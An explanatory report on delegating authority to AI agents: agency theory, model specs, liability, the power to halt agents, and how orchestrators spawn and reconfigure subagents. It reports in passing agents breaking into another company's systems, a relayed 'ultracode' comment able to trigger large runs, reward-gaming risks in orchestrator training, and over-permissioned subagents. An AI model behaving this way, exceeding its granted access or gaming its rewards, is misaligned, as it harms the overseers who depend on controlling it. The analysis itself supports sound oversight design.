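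Aghion and Tirole suggest a partial remedy in a footnote. An uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the worst project. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other party can verify immediately, without effort or expense. In version B, the clerk could require every proposal to include the order record and the customer's photograph of the damage. A written explanation from the agent would be soft information, because the clerk could verify it only by repeating the investigation.

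The model also applies to version C, in which the agent decides small refunds outright. Delegation makes more sense when a decision matters little to the principal or when she can trust the agent's choice. It makes less sense when she is already well informed, and once E is at least as large as α, she gains nothing from letting an informed agent choose for her. For a clerk who recognises the right answer on sight 95% of the time, an agent whose choices deliver 90% of the value is no improvement, unless the clerk is short of time.

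Aghion and Tirole use the term contingent delegation for an arrangement between approval in advance and full delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal reviews the result and reverses it if the loss is large enough to justify doing so. Suppose reversing a refund costs a retailer $30 in staff time and goodwill. The retailer would leave a $12 overpayment alone but pursue one of $190. The arrangement depends on the action being easy enough to reverse, so it suits store credit better than bank transfers and would not suit deleting a customer database.

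### Whose instructions should bind an agent

Companies that train models have written their own rules about authority. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and released a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

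OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In version C, the retailer is the developer, and a customer who can write to the agent directly is a user. The customer's demand for $500 therefore does not override the retailer's limit.

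Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself and take precedence over everyone else's. User-level principles hold unless the user explicitly overrides them, while guidelines are weaker defaults that can be overridden implicitly. However, OpenAI moved the duty to control and communicate side effects, which matters to agents, from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz disliked the change, although it may make little practical difference, given how much users could already decide.

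The model should check with the user when it expects they might not stand by the request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity they might want. It should also ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative. It may predict what the user would choose after more thought, but it should not treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". In Fama and Jensen's terms, predicting ratification does not count as ratification, so a refund agent that is 97% sure the clerk would approve a $260 payment must still ask for approval.

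Mowshowitz also reports a new rule against getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not pay more than $200 should not start another agent to pay $300 on its behalf. Earlier versions of the Spec are the best guide to how much authority a subagent's output has. By default they gave no authority to text returned by a tool, so a model should treat any instruction in it as information. If a subagent's results reach the orchestrator as tool output, and the chain of command is as stable as Mowshowitz found, the orchestrator may use those results but has no duty to obey instructions in them.

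Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and individuals that build on the model), and users. It generally gives them trust in that order, though the ranking is not strict. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, and an AI agent can fill either role. An orchestrator therefore acts as an operator or user for its subagents and can give them instructions. The orchestrator treats what they send back as information to weigh, as it would a document or a search result.

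Anthropic's constitution says Claude should look for ways to keep working on long tasks, because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. For instance, Claude can ask a question and work on something else in the meantime, or make choices that are easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. If another agent passes on an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and should check the report when the action is consequential. So a subagent in version D that reads "the manager has agreed to $2,000" in a message from a fellow subagent still lacks permission from anyone entitled to give it.

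Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as focused more on character and virtue. The companies' approaches to oversight are similar. In its new section, OpenAI asks the model to remain correctable, make its actions easy to follow and support attempts to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight, and lets it object openly while complying or declining to take part.

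Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) includes this line near the top of its advice to companies building agents. The retailer therefore still needs its $200 limit in the payment tool. The documents matter most for choices that no tool can check, such as whether a request is unusual enough that the agent should ask about it.

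### Passing authority down a chain

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind examine long chains of agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a subject that isn't the main focus of either company's document. They argue that delegating a task means transferring authority as well as dividing up the work. In their view, the two sides also have to settle who is responsible, where the role ends, what the task is for and how each can trust the other. Either side can be a person or an AI agent.

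One of their proposals is to delegate a task only when someone can verify the result. If the result is too vague to check, the delegator should keep dividing the task until each part can be checked. For example, the result of "Handle these 20 complaints well" is too vague to check, but the result of "For each complaint, record the order number, the price paid and a decision under the refund policy" can be checked, except in unusual cases where people would disagree about the policy.

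Responsibility is harder to pass on than work. Suppose the retailer instructs an orchestrator, the orchestrator instructs a subagent, and the subagent hires an outside agent to assess photographs of damage. If the assessment is wrong, each party can blame the next. Tomašev and colleagues want each delegator to be responsible for checking the agent directly below it, so the orchestrator would check the subagent's work and how the subagent checked the outside agent. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and get new authority from a person.

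The second option is practical, and a harness could enforce it. The first is incomplete, because an orchestrator that "accepts responsibility" has no money to compensate anyone. Its promise is meaningful only if a company agrees to cover the loss, and responsibility then depends on a contract between firms. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework for designing such systems but do not test it on working agents.

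The retailer's decision rights also change when the chain of agents extends to another firm. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases by how much common governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and no organisation can act on the whole system alone. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. Version D is under singular governance as long as the retailer runs all 21 agents. If its subagents start settling damage claims with a courier company's agents, the retailer can still lower its own agents' limits, but it has no right to lower the courier's or to inspect how the courier's agent reached its offer.

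### Who answers for what an agent does

The law has two established rules for people who act on behalf of others. A principal is bound by what an agent does within the authority the principal gave, or appeared to give. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Neither rule fits software exactly, because each assumes that the agent or employee is a legal person who could also be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person and a court can't order it to pay, so the loss has to fall on some person or company.

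Early decisions suggest that the company using the system will often be liable for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The chatbot had only produced text, so a company can owe damages even when its software takes no state-changing action. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two parties' software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

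For the 400 refunds, this probably means the retailer bears the cost of a mistaken payment, whether a clerk, one agent or a subagent made it. A customer who received too little can complain to the retailer without knowing which of them set the amount. The retailer may have a claim against the harness supplier or the model developer, depending on their contracts and on what went wrong. One tribunal ruling on a small claim doesn't establish how courts will divide a large loss among several companies, especially when each company's agent followed its instructions.

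There is still little scholarship on the question. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for work on governing agentic AI published from 2020 to 2025. From more than 3,000 results they kept 21 peer-reviewed papers, most of them conceptual. Several address the legal problem directly, including one on how far an employer's liability for its staff offers an analogy. Raji and Bashir found only one governance framework dedicated to agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and product safety still apply to agents, even where no rules are specific to them.

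### The power to halt

While an agent is still making bad payments, deciding who may stop it is more urgent than deciding who is liable for the losses. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that a stop button is only part of the answer, and that a legal system must also determine who has authority to stop what, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

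Perez begins with one of the simplest cases of decision rights, an escalator's stop button. The danger is visible, the button is labelled, and anyone may press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority to stop it, but that authority had no effect until someone used it.

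A group of agents is much harder to stop because control is divided among several companies, stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere, and a capable system may work around the attempt. In version D, shutting down the orchestrator does not necessarily shut down its 20 subagents. The retailer can revoke their access to the payment tool, the payment provider can freeze the account, and the model's developer can cut off the model, but each sees only part of what is happening. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing whose they were.

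Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported AI incidents, under a protocol fixed in advance, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, no one did. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. This suggests that agents need more than a clearer chain of command, since the people in charge may have the right to stop an agent but no means of doing it.

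The 80% is not a failure rate for attempts to stop AI systems, because incident collections only record harm that people noticed and reported. A system that an operator halted before it did damage is unlikely to appear in them. The coders also worked from reports, which may leave out a stop that the company never announced. The comparison between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the overall figure, though under-reporting could differ between them too.

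Perez's survey covers forty legal instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, of which only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe state. The Act gives little detail on who must press the button or what a safe state is. Simply halting a refund system that has paid 230 of 400 customers, for example, might leave some payments half recorded.

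The United States has no federal law on who may order an AI system to stop, and state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. The government did force a stop in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a process set out in statute, with clear technical grounds. Businesses whose agents ran on those models lost access through no fault of their own, so people an operator has never dealt with can halt its agents.

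Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities could order emergency stops at the infrastructure level, such as in cloud computing, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. Some stops will still fail, so Perez also wants safeguards for those cases, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Existing rules are weakest on what comes after a halt. None of the forty instruments fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what records to preserve or when the system may resume. The retailer would need those records before restarting version D, because a subagent that can't check which customers have already received their money may pay them again.

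## How one agent creates and changes other agents

In version D, the orchestrator creates its 20 subagents with tool calls while the job is running. Most public information about this process comes from the companies and researchers who build such systems. Their descriptions are good evidence of what the software can do, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because developers choose which results to publish.

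### Creating a subagent, step by step

*OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a software kit for building agents that can create other agents while they work. In one case, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 had to reproduce a known security flaw in libarchive, a library that unpacks compressed files, by writing a file that would crash it. The first file caused no crash. The agent then planned to watch the program in a debugger, which pauses a program and shows what it is doing.

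The agent treated debugging as a separate job and called OpenSage's creation tool. The call takes a name (here gdb_helper), written instructions, a model, a list of tools and a short description. The parent agent can name any available model or write "inherit" to give the child the parent's model. OpenSage turned these settings into a new agent and stored it, but did not run it yet. The parent then used a second tool call to ask the new agent to find out what the program did when it opened the file.

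The child started with its own context and ran its own loop. It loaded the program and the file, set points where the program should pause, and stepped through the code. Then it returned a status, a short summary and a few observations, which showed the parent where the program had left the expected path. The parent corrected the file, and the corrected file crashed libarchive. The parent had read only a few lines about the debugging session, and the full record stayed outside its context.

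*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, formally defines the creation call. A new agent hᵢ has a role description rᵢ, a model mᵢ, a set of tools τᵢ and a local context cᵢ, which contains its part of the task. For a subagent in version D, rᵢ might be "refund agent for damaged goods", τᵢ the order look-up and the payment tool, and cᵢ the refund policy and 20 complaints.

A manager would also want to set where the child agent works and how much it may spend. The four items include neither, and the creation call that Li and colleagues print has no budget field, so the harness has to provide both. OpenSage runs each set of tools in a container, an isolated software environment, and connects the containers to a shared workspace for files. A spending limit would need separate software.

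### The pool, the memory and the message board

OpenSage keeps every agent it creates in a pool. A parent can search the pool by name or description and reuse an agent instead of creating another. Each time a parent runs a stored agent, the software copies it, gives the copy the task and deletes the copy afterwards. The orchestrator in version D could therefore define one agent for complaints about broken lamps and run it on several batches.

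Short-term memory keeps a record of what the copies did, linking each agent's tool calls and results to those of the agents it called. To check a summary, a parent can ask a dedicated memory agent, in plain language, to search the full record. The memory agent cannot alter that record, but it can add, change and delete entries in long-term memory, a store of general knowledge that all the agents share. If one subagent learned that a courier had dropped a pallet of lamps, the others could look it up. They could also retrieve a mistaken entry, such as a note that lamps never need a photograph.

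When several subagents work on the same task at once, OpenSage tells them about one another and gives them a shared message board. It tracks how much of the board each agent has read and attaches any new messages to that agent's next tool result, so agents don't have to check the board themselves.

A child agent has all its parent's features, so it can create children of its own. Li and colleagues describe two common arrangements. A parent can split a task and give each part to a different subagent, or give several subagents the same task but different plans, then merge their answers.

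The OpenSage paper tested the first arrangement on 300 tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce real security flaws. Without the ability to create subagents, the agent solved substantially fewer tasks. Its context also filled up more often, so the software had to summarise it an average of 13.1 times per task, up from 6.4. This supports the explanation that subagents help by keeping details out of the parent's context. In the paper's headline comparison, OpenSage solved 60.2% of CyberGym tasks and the rival kit OpenHands solved 39.4% with the same model. That result is less informative about the effect of creating subagents, because OpenSage also had special tools for security work.

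The models sometimes misused these features. In one run, GPT-5 listed the pool, found it empty, and still called an agent named "generic_consultant". When the call failed, it created an agent with that name. In another run, it created a subagent only to read code but also gave the subagent tools for running and attacking the program. The subagent followed its instructions and did no harm. The equivalent in version D would be a subagent that should only examine photographs but can also make payments.

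### Who decides which agents exist

In the simplest arrangement, a developer fixes the roles. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, from May 2026, documents an early version of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents through Anthropic's platform. The developer lists up to 20 agents, each with its own instructions and tools. In the example, an engineering lead can call a code reviewer and a test writer. The lead chooses when to call them and can run several copies of each, but it cannot add a role that the developer did not list.

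An orchestrator can also invent the roles during the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 product in which a lead agent plans a search, saves the plan to memory and creates subagents to research different aspects of the question. After reading their findings, it either creates more subagents or finishes. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. Anthropic's engineers set this general sequence in advance, but the lead agent chooses how many subagents to create and what each should do.

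Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so the engineers added guidelines to the prompt. Under these guidelines, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. The guidelines are instructions and don't change what the system is permitted to do, so they make 50 subagents less likely but still possible.

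Anthropic also built an agent that changes how other agents work. It tested a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description so that later agents would avoid the problems it had found. Agents using the new description completed their tasks in 40% less time. This is a reconfiguration by the definition used here, even though the agent changed only a few sentences.

### Training a model to create agents

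Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained its orchestrator to create subagents. The company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea to a woman who was writing a program to coordinate Kimi's searches. At line 100 she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't do it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* explains the training method for the 2026 model of that name. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Only the orchestrator learns. The subagents it creates are frozen, which means that training does not change them. The reward for an answer is

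r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. Moonshot found that using r_perf alone often led to "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator did all the work itself and never learned to delegate. The company therefore added r_parallel, which rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator gets no reward just for creating subagents.

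Moonshot also measured the length of a job in a way that favours parallel work:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t).

The critical steps in each stage t are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes 5 steps to divide the 400 complaints, and each of 20 subagents then takes 60 steps. The job has 65 critical steps, compared with 1,200 if one agent handled every complaint at the same pace. Dividing the work unevenly makes the job longer. If one subagent gets an unusually hard batch and needs 150 steps, the total rises to 155.

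The measure reflects waiting time but not total work. In the first example, the agents take 1,205 steps in total, and a customer billed by the token pays for every step. Extra subagents that finish before the slowest one don't increase the measure, unless creating them takes the orchestrator more steps.

Moonshot reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and can finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, says that K2.5's successor, K2.6, reportedly reaches 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Of the industrial systems in the survey, K2.5 was the only one whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way, but Moonshot did not give enough detail for others to reproduce the training. A retailer could read and edit the guidelines in a prompt like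 Anthropic's, but it would have no such text to work from for a habit the orchestrator learned in training.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems go further and change an agent's code. They are named after the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead.

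The process starts with one coding agent, which produces a modified version of its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of agents, from which the system picks the parents of the next versions. With the archive, the system can develop several lines of agents at once instead of building only on the best one.

The agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Some of the gain may be specific to those tests, because the system also uses test results to guide its search.

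A coding agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself, because both are programming, but an agent that handles refunds doesn't get this benefit. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which produces the next version, in one editable program. The meta agent can rewrite itself as well as the task agent, so the method of making improvements can also improve. If the retailer used this design, the meta agent could revise both the refund agent and the rules for changing it.

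People can check these changes more easily when they happen before an agent is used than while it is working. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds and tests new versions in a separate search, so a person could inspect one before anyone uses it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it repairs software. An approval given at the start of a job might therefore no longer cover the agent by the end.

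### Workflows that an agent writes

Commercial products now let an agent design the process as well as the roles. Anthropic added "dynamic workflows" to its coding agent Claude Code in late May 2026. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes the feature as Claude writing its own harness for the job. The October 2026 version of Claude Managed Agents has dynamic workflows too.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains how workflows differ from ordinary subagents in that service. With subagents, the main agent reads each report and chooses what to do next. With a workflow, the main agent writes a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results between them. For the refunds, one agent could propose an amount for each complaint in the first phase, and another could check it in the second. Ordinary code could add up the total, which is more reliable than asking a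 language model to remember it.

In Managed Agents, subagents and workflows are both on by default. The main agent can use agents that the developer has listed or define new ones, which Anthropic calls inline agents. Subagents can't delegate to other subagents, and a session can have at most 25 subagent threads at a time, including idle ones. Agents in a workflow don't count towards that limit.

A workflow starts without anyone's approval. The developer can tell the agent to present its plan and wait for approval, but Anthropic warns that "nothing enforces this". Permission rules still cover the tools that the workflow's agents call. The retailer could therefore require approval for every payment, but could not require it before the workflow creates the agents that request those payments.

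According to Anthropic's *Reference*, a user's interrupt stops the main agent but does not end any workflow run. Turning workflows off in the agent's settings does not affect sessions already under way, because each session copies the settings when it starts. A session budget pauses the workflow once spending reaches the limit, but the developer can set one only when creating the session.

Claude Code limits a workflow to 16 agents at a time by default and 1,000 per run, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. In manual mode, the user normally approves each run and can read the script first. In automatic mode, one approval covers later runs, and the "ultracode" setting removes the need for that approval too.

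The word "ultracode" in a prompt also starts a workflow. In earlier versions of Claude Code, it worked even when other software relayed a comment on a code change into the conversation and the comment contained the word, so someone other than the user could have started a large run. Anthropic has since restricted the keyword to prompts that the user types. Users can still get more agents than they asked for. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" feature, a subagent that Claude names becomes a member of a team, even if the user didn't request one.

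### What a subagent inherits

A new agent gets some of its settings from its parent, some from the developer and some from the session.

| | OpenSage subagent | Listed agent in Managed Agents | Inline agent in Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Parent writes them | Developer writes them | Main agent or workflow writes them |
| Model | Parent chooses | Developer chooses | Same as main agent |
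| Tools | Parent chooses | Developer chooses | Same as main agent |
| Conversation history | Empty, or a summary of the parent's | Separate | Separate |
| Budget | No field in the published call | Shared session budget, if set | Shared session budget, if set |

Inline agents carry the greatest risk of excess permissions because they receive all of the main agent's tools. Anthropic states that a developer cannot narrow an inline agent's access to outside servers. If the orchestrator created an inline agent to examine photographs, that agent would also have the payment tool. To prevent this, the retailer can turn inline agents off and list a photograph agent that has no payment tool.

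Subagents can also share an identity. In Managed Agents, stored passwords and keys belong to the session, and every agent that connects to a given outside service uses the same ones. If all 21 agents in version D can pay refunds, the payment provider sees one account. The retailer can trace a bad payment to a particular agent through the session's records, which have a separate thread for each agent, but probably not through the provider's statement.

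A parent agent's instructions do not necessarily carry the user's authority. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier reviews actions, and it does not treat text that a workflow script sends to a subagent as a request from the user. If a script tells a subagent "the user has approved this deletion", that statement therefore does not count as the user's approval. This is consistent with the developers' rules on passing authority between agents.

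### A limit that multiplies

Version D can pay out $80,000 because each of the 20 subagents inherits the limit of $200 per refund and nobody sets a total. A single agent handling all 400 complaints under the same limit could pay out just as much, but dividing the work removes the one agent that could have kept a running total.

Restarts can increase the exposure. If a workflow agent in Claude Code produces no output for too long, Claude Code restarts it with the same prompt but no record of the first attempt, and any changes the agent has already made remain in place. If a similar harness ran the refunds and each subagent stalled once just after its last payment, the exposure would double to $160,000, unless the payment tool blocked second refunds on the same order.

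The retailer could enforce its $10,000 total by giving each subagent $500. This is simple, but a subagent with several expensive complaints might run out while others have money left. A shared counter in the payment tool avoids that problem by checking every refund against what remains of the $10,000. Anthropic's session budget would not enforce this total, because it limits what the retailer spends on running the agents, not what they refund to customers.

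### What the handover loses

A subagent has only the information its parent passes on and what it can look up. Anthropic found that the parent's brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of Anthropic's research system used short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

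Rules and exceptions can disappear in the same way. Suppose the manager tells the orchestrator that customers affected by the dropped pallet don't need to send photographs. If the orchestrator leaves this out of its briefs, all 20 subagents will ask for photographs, even though each is following its instructions.

Information also gets lost when subagents report back. If every subagent sees two complaints about the same lamp and reports "20 cases closed", nobody learns that there were 40 complaints. A message board like OpenSage's could reveal the pattern. The orchestrator could also ask for a count by product, but it would have to think of that before writing the briefs or send the subagents back to their records. In the 2025 research system, the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked.

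The loss grows when subagents can create subagents. Suppose each agent may create five others, to a depth of three levels below the first. One request can then produce

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

If each agent creates five others, down to three levels below the first, the first agent has 155 agents below it but reads only five reports, which summarise those from the lower levels. If each of the 155 processes 40,000 tokens and reports back in 1,000, the first agent reads 5,000 tokens of reports on about 6.2 million tokens of work, less than 0.1%. A fourth level would bring the total to 781 agents, including the first, which would still read five reports. If delegation were limited to one level, as it is for subagents in Managed Agents, a main agent with five subagents would read a report from every one of them.

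### What the extra agents cost

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These ratios come from Anthropic's own data, and adding agents won't necessarily increase token use by the same amount elsewhere. Part of the difference is because people give research systems longer jobs than they give chat assistants.

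In its 2026 documentation, Anthropic says that a Claude Code workflow can use "meaningfully more tokens" than a conversation about the same task, but gives no such ratio. By default, the software displays a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. Anthropic advises trying a workflow on a small part of the job first. The retailer could try it on 10 complaints before running it on 400.

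Running subagents on cheaper models can reduce costs. In 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned and reviewed the work, and subagents running the smaller GPT-5 Mini carried it out. This combination matched GPT-5's success rate on a set of command-line tasks and cost less than Gemini 3 Pro alone. In Managed Agents, a developer who wants this saving has to list the cheaper agents in advance, because inline agents always use the main agent's model.

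## The argument that self-organising agents pose a problem of organisational design

When the orchestrator in version D hands out 400 complaints, it does part of a department manager's job. It chooses how many workers there will be, which complaints each one gets, how much each may spend and whether anyone checks the results. Several researchers have concluded that people who build such systems have to design an organisation as well as an agent. Their case comes down to five steps:

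1. Creating workers, dividing a task among them, granting them authority and arranging checks are organisational choices.
2. An agent that spawns or reconfigures other agents makes these choices while the task is running.
3. A group's results depend on these choices as well as on how good each member is.
4. Tests of a single agent do not reveal what effect the choices will have.
5. So specifying and testing one agent is not enough. Somebody also has to specify and test the coordination structure, or the way the agents arrive at one.

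The first step applies the definition of organisational design, so no experiment could refute it, although a critic could call the definition too broad. The second step is partly factual. Claude Managed Agents already lets a main agent define new agents and write the workflow that connects them, so the claim is true of at least one commercial product. It is less true of a system whose developer lists every role beforehand.

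Simple arithmetic supports a weak version of the claim that results depend on structure. Suppose each subagent settles 95% of its complaints correctly, which leaves 20 mistakes in 400. If the orchestrator adds a checker that catches three quarters of the mistakes, 5 remain. If the checker runs on the same model and misses most of the same mistakes, it might catch only a quarter, leaving 15. The subagents are equally accurate in all three cases. Experiments are needed to measure how large such differences are in working systems.

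Step 4 needs the most evidence, because results could depend on structure and still be easy to predict from tests of the members. In the example, anyone who knew how often the checker caught mistakes could calculate the result. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective behaviour often can't be predicted this way. It cites populations of agents that developed a strong shared bias although the agents showed none individually. That supports the claim for large groups whose members interact repeatedly, but it is weaker evidence about 20 subagents that never exchange a message.

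The conclusion follows if the other steps hold and the effects are big enough to justify testing. A retailer might reasonably ignore a structure that changes two small refunds in 400.

### Organisation theory for computers

The idea is older than language models. *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems* (Fox, 1981) applied management theory to distributed systems, in which several computers share a job, by treating them as analogous to human organisations. Fox argued that the best way to distribute a system depends on how complex and uncertain its tasks are and how limited its resources are.

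*A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) explains that Fox distinguished several kinds of hierarchy by who makes the decisions. In a simple hierarchy, one member at the top decides everything. In a uniform hierarchy, the members who have both the information and the authority decide, and each level passes upward only what it has to. In a multi-divisional hierarchy, each division has complete control over its own product. Version D could take any of these forms. The orchestrator could approve every refund itself, let subagents decide refunds up to $200 and refer larger ones upward, or give one subagent full control over lamps.

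*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) made such comparisons more exact. It defines an organisational structure by its goals, its tasks, the actors (people or machines) who perform them, a method of assigning tasks to actors, and a way for actors to communicate. It compares structures by three costs. Production costs cover the capacity needed to do the work and the delay in doing it. Coordination costs cover the links and messages needed to assign the work. Vulnerability costs are the losses from a failure before the organisation can adapt.

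Suppose the retailer sells lamps, rugs and chairs, and every refund needs one agent to read the order and another to assess the photograph. In what Malone calls a product hierarchy, each product has its own pair of agents. Assigning the work takes few messages, but a surge of lamp complaints overloads the lamp agents while the rug agents sit idle. A functional hierarchy pools the photograph agents under one manager, which evens out the load but takes more messages. If one photograph agent fails, the manager can give its work to another, but if the manager fails, refunds stop for all three products. In a decentralised market, a coordinator for each product asks every photograph agent for a bid. This takes the most messages but is the least vulnerable to failures.

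None of these structures has the lowest costs of all three kinds. Malone's comparison assumes a fixed number of workers, but agents that can create other agents can change that number. An overloaded lamp division can create another photograph agent, so pooling saves less than it would in a firm. Groups of agents might therefore settle on different structures from companies even if they face the same kinds of cost.

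Malone checked the model against the history of American business. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of firms organised by function fell from about 60% to about 10%, while the share organised by product rose from about 20% to about 75%. Malone argues that efficiency had grown faster in production than in coordination, so firms moved to a structure that needed less coordination. The history fits the model but doesn't confirm it, since other scholars had attributed the same change to overloaded top executives.

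### Agents that split and merge

Fox and Malone left the choice of structure to a human designer. Corkill and Lesser (1983), in *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination*, proposed organisational self-design, in which a system chooses its own organisation and adapts it as conditions change.

*An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems* (Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser, 1990) applied the idea to production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. An overloaded agent could split into several that could work at the same time (decomposition), and agents could merge when the load lightened, which freed hardware (composition). *Organization self-design of distributed production systems* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) explains that both operations change the number of agents and how knowledge is spread among them. The designers therefore had to formalise "organizational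 knowledge", meaning knowledge of which agents might interact and which had to.

*An Organizational Approach to Real-Time Continuous Problem Solving* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) describes a problem in which agents should not always split as far as they can. Requests arrived continuously at varying rates, each needed a useful answer within a time limit, and several organisations shared the same processors. An organisation that always split to the maximum would occupy processors that the others needed. The agents therefore reorganised to even out response times, and in simulations, splitting and merging let them adapt to changing demand.

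A retailer using this method might have 20 refund agents on the morning after a product recall and three by the evening. The number would depend on the workload, which an engineer can measure. The orchestrator in version D instead decides how many subagents to use based on its own interpretation of the task, and it also sets their spending limits and assigns checks. The simulations show that programs can usefully reorganise themselves while running, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent will choose well when reorganising also means granting authority.

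Developers of today's products have given less attention to merging agents than to spawning them, but older research treats the two as a pair. Horling and Lesser describe a related method, cloning, in which an overloaded agent copies itself and gives the copy some of its tasks. Each clone uses additional resources and may have to send its results further, so the system merges or deletes clones whose overhead outweighs their contribution.

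### Structures and links

Horling and Lesser define the organisation of a group of agents as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern its behaviour. Their survey covers ten types of organisation, six of which are easy to picture in the refund department.

| Structure | How it might handle refunds | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | An orchestrator gives each subagent a batch | Copes well with large groups | Bottlenecks, and a failure at the top can affect everyone |
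| Team | Agents plan the whole batch together | Can take on larger tasks | More communication |
| Coalition | Agents with lamp complaints join forces until they have settled them | Strength in numbers | Forming the group may cost more than it gains |
| Federation | One agent represents each group to the others | Members can come and go easily | The representatives can become bottlenecks |
| Market | Agents bid for complaints | Allocates work well | Bidders may collude |
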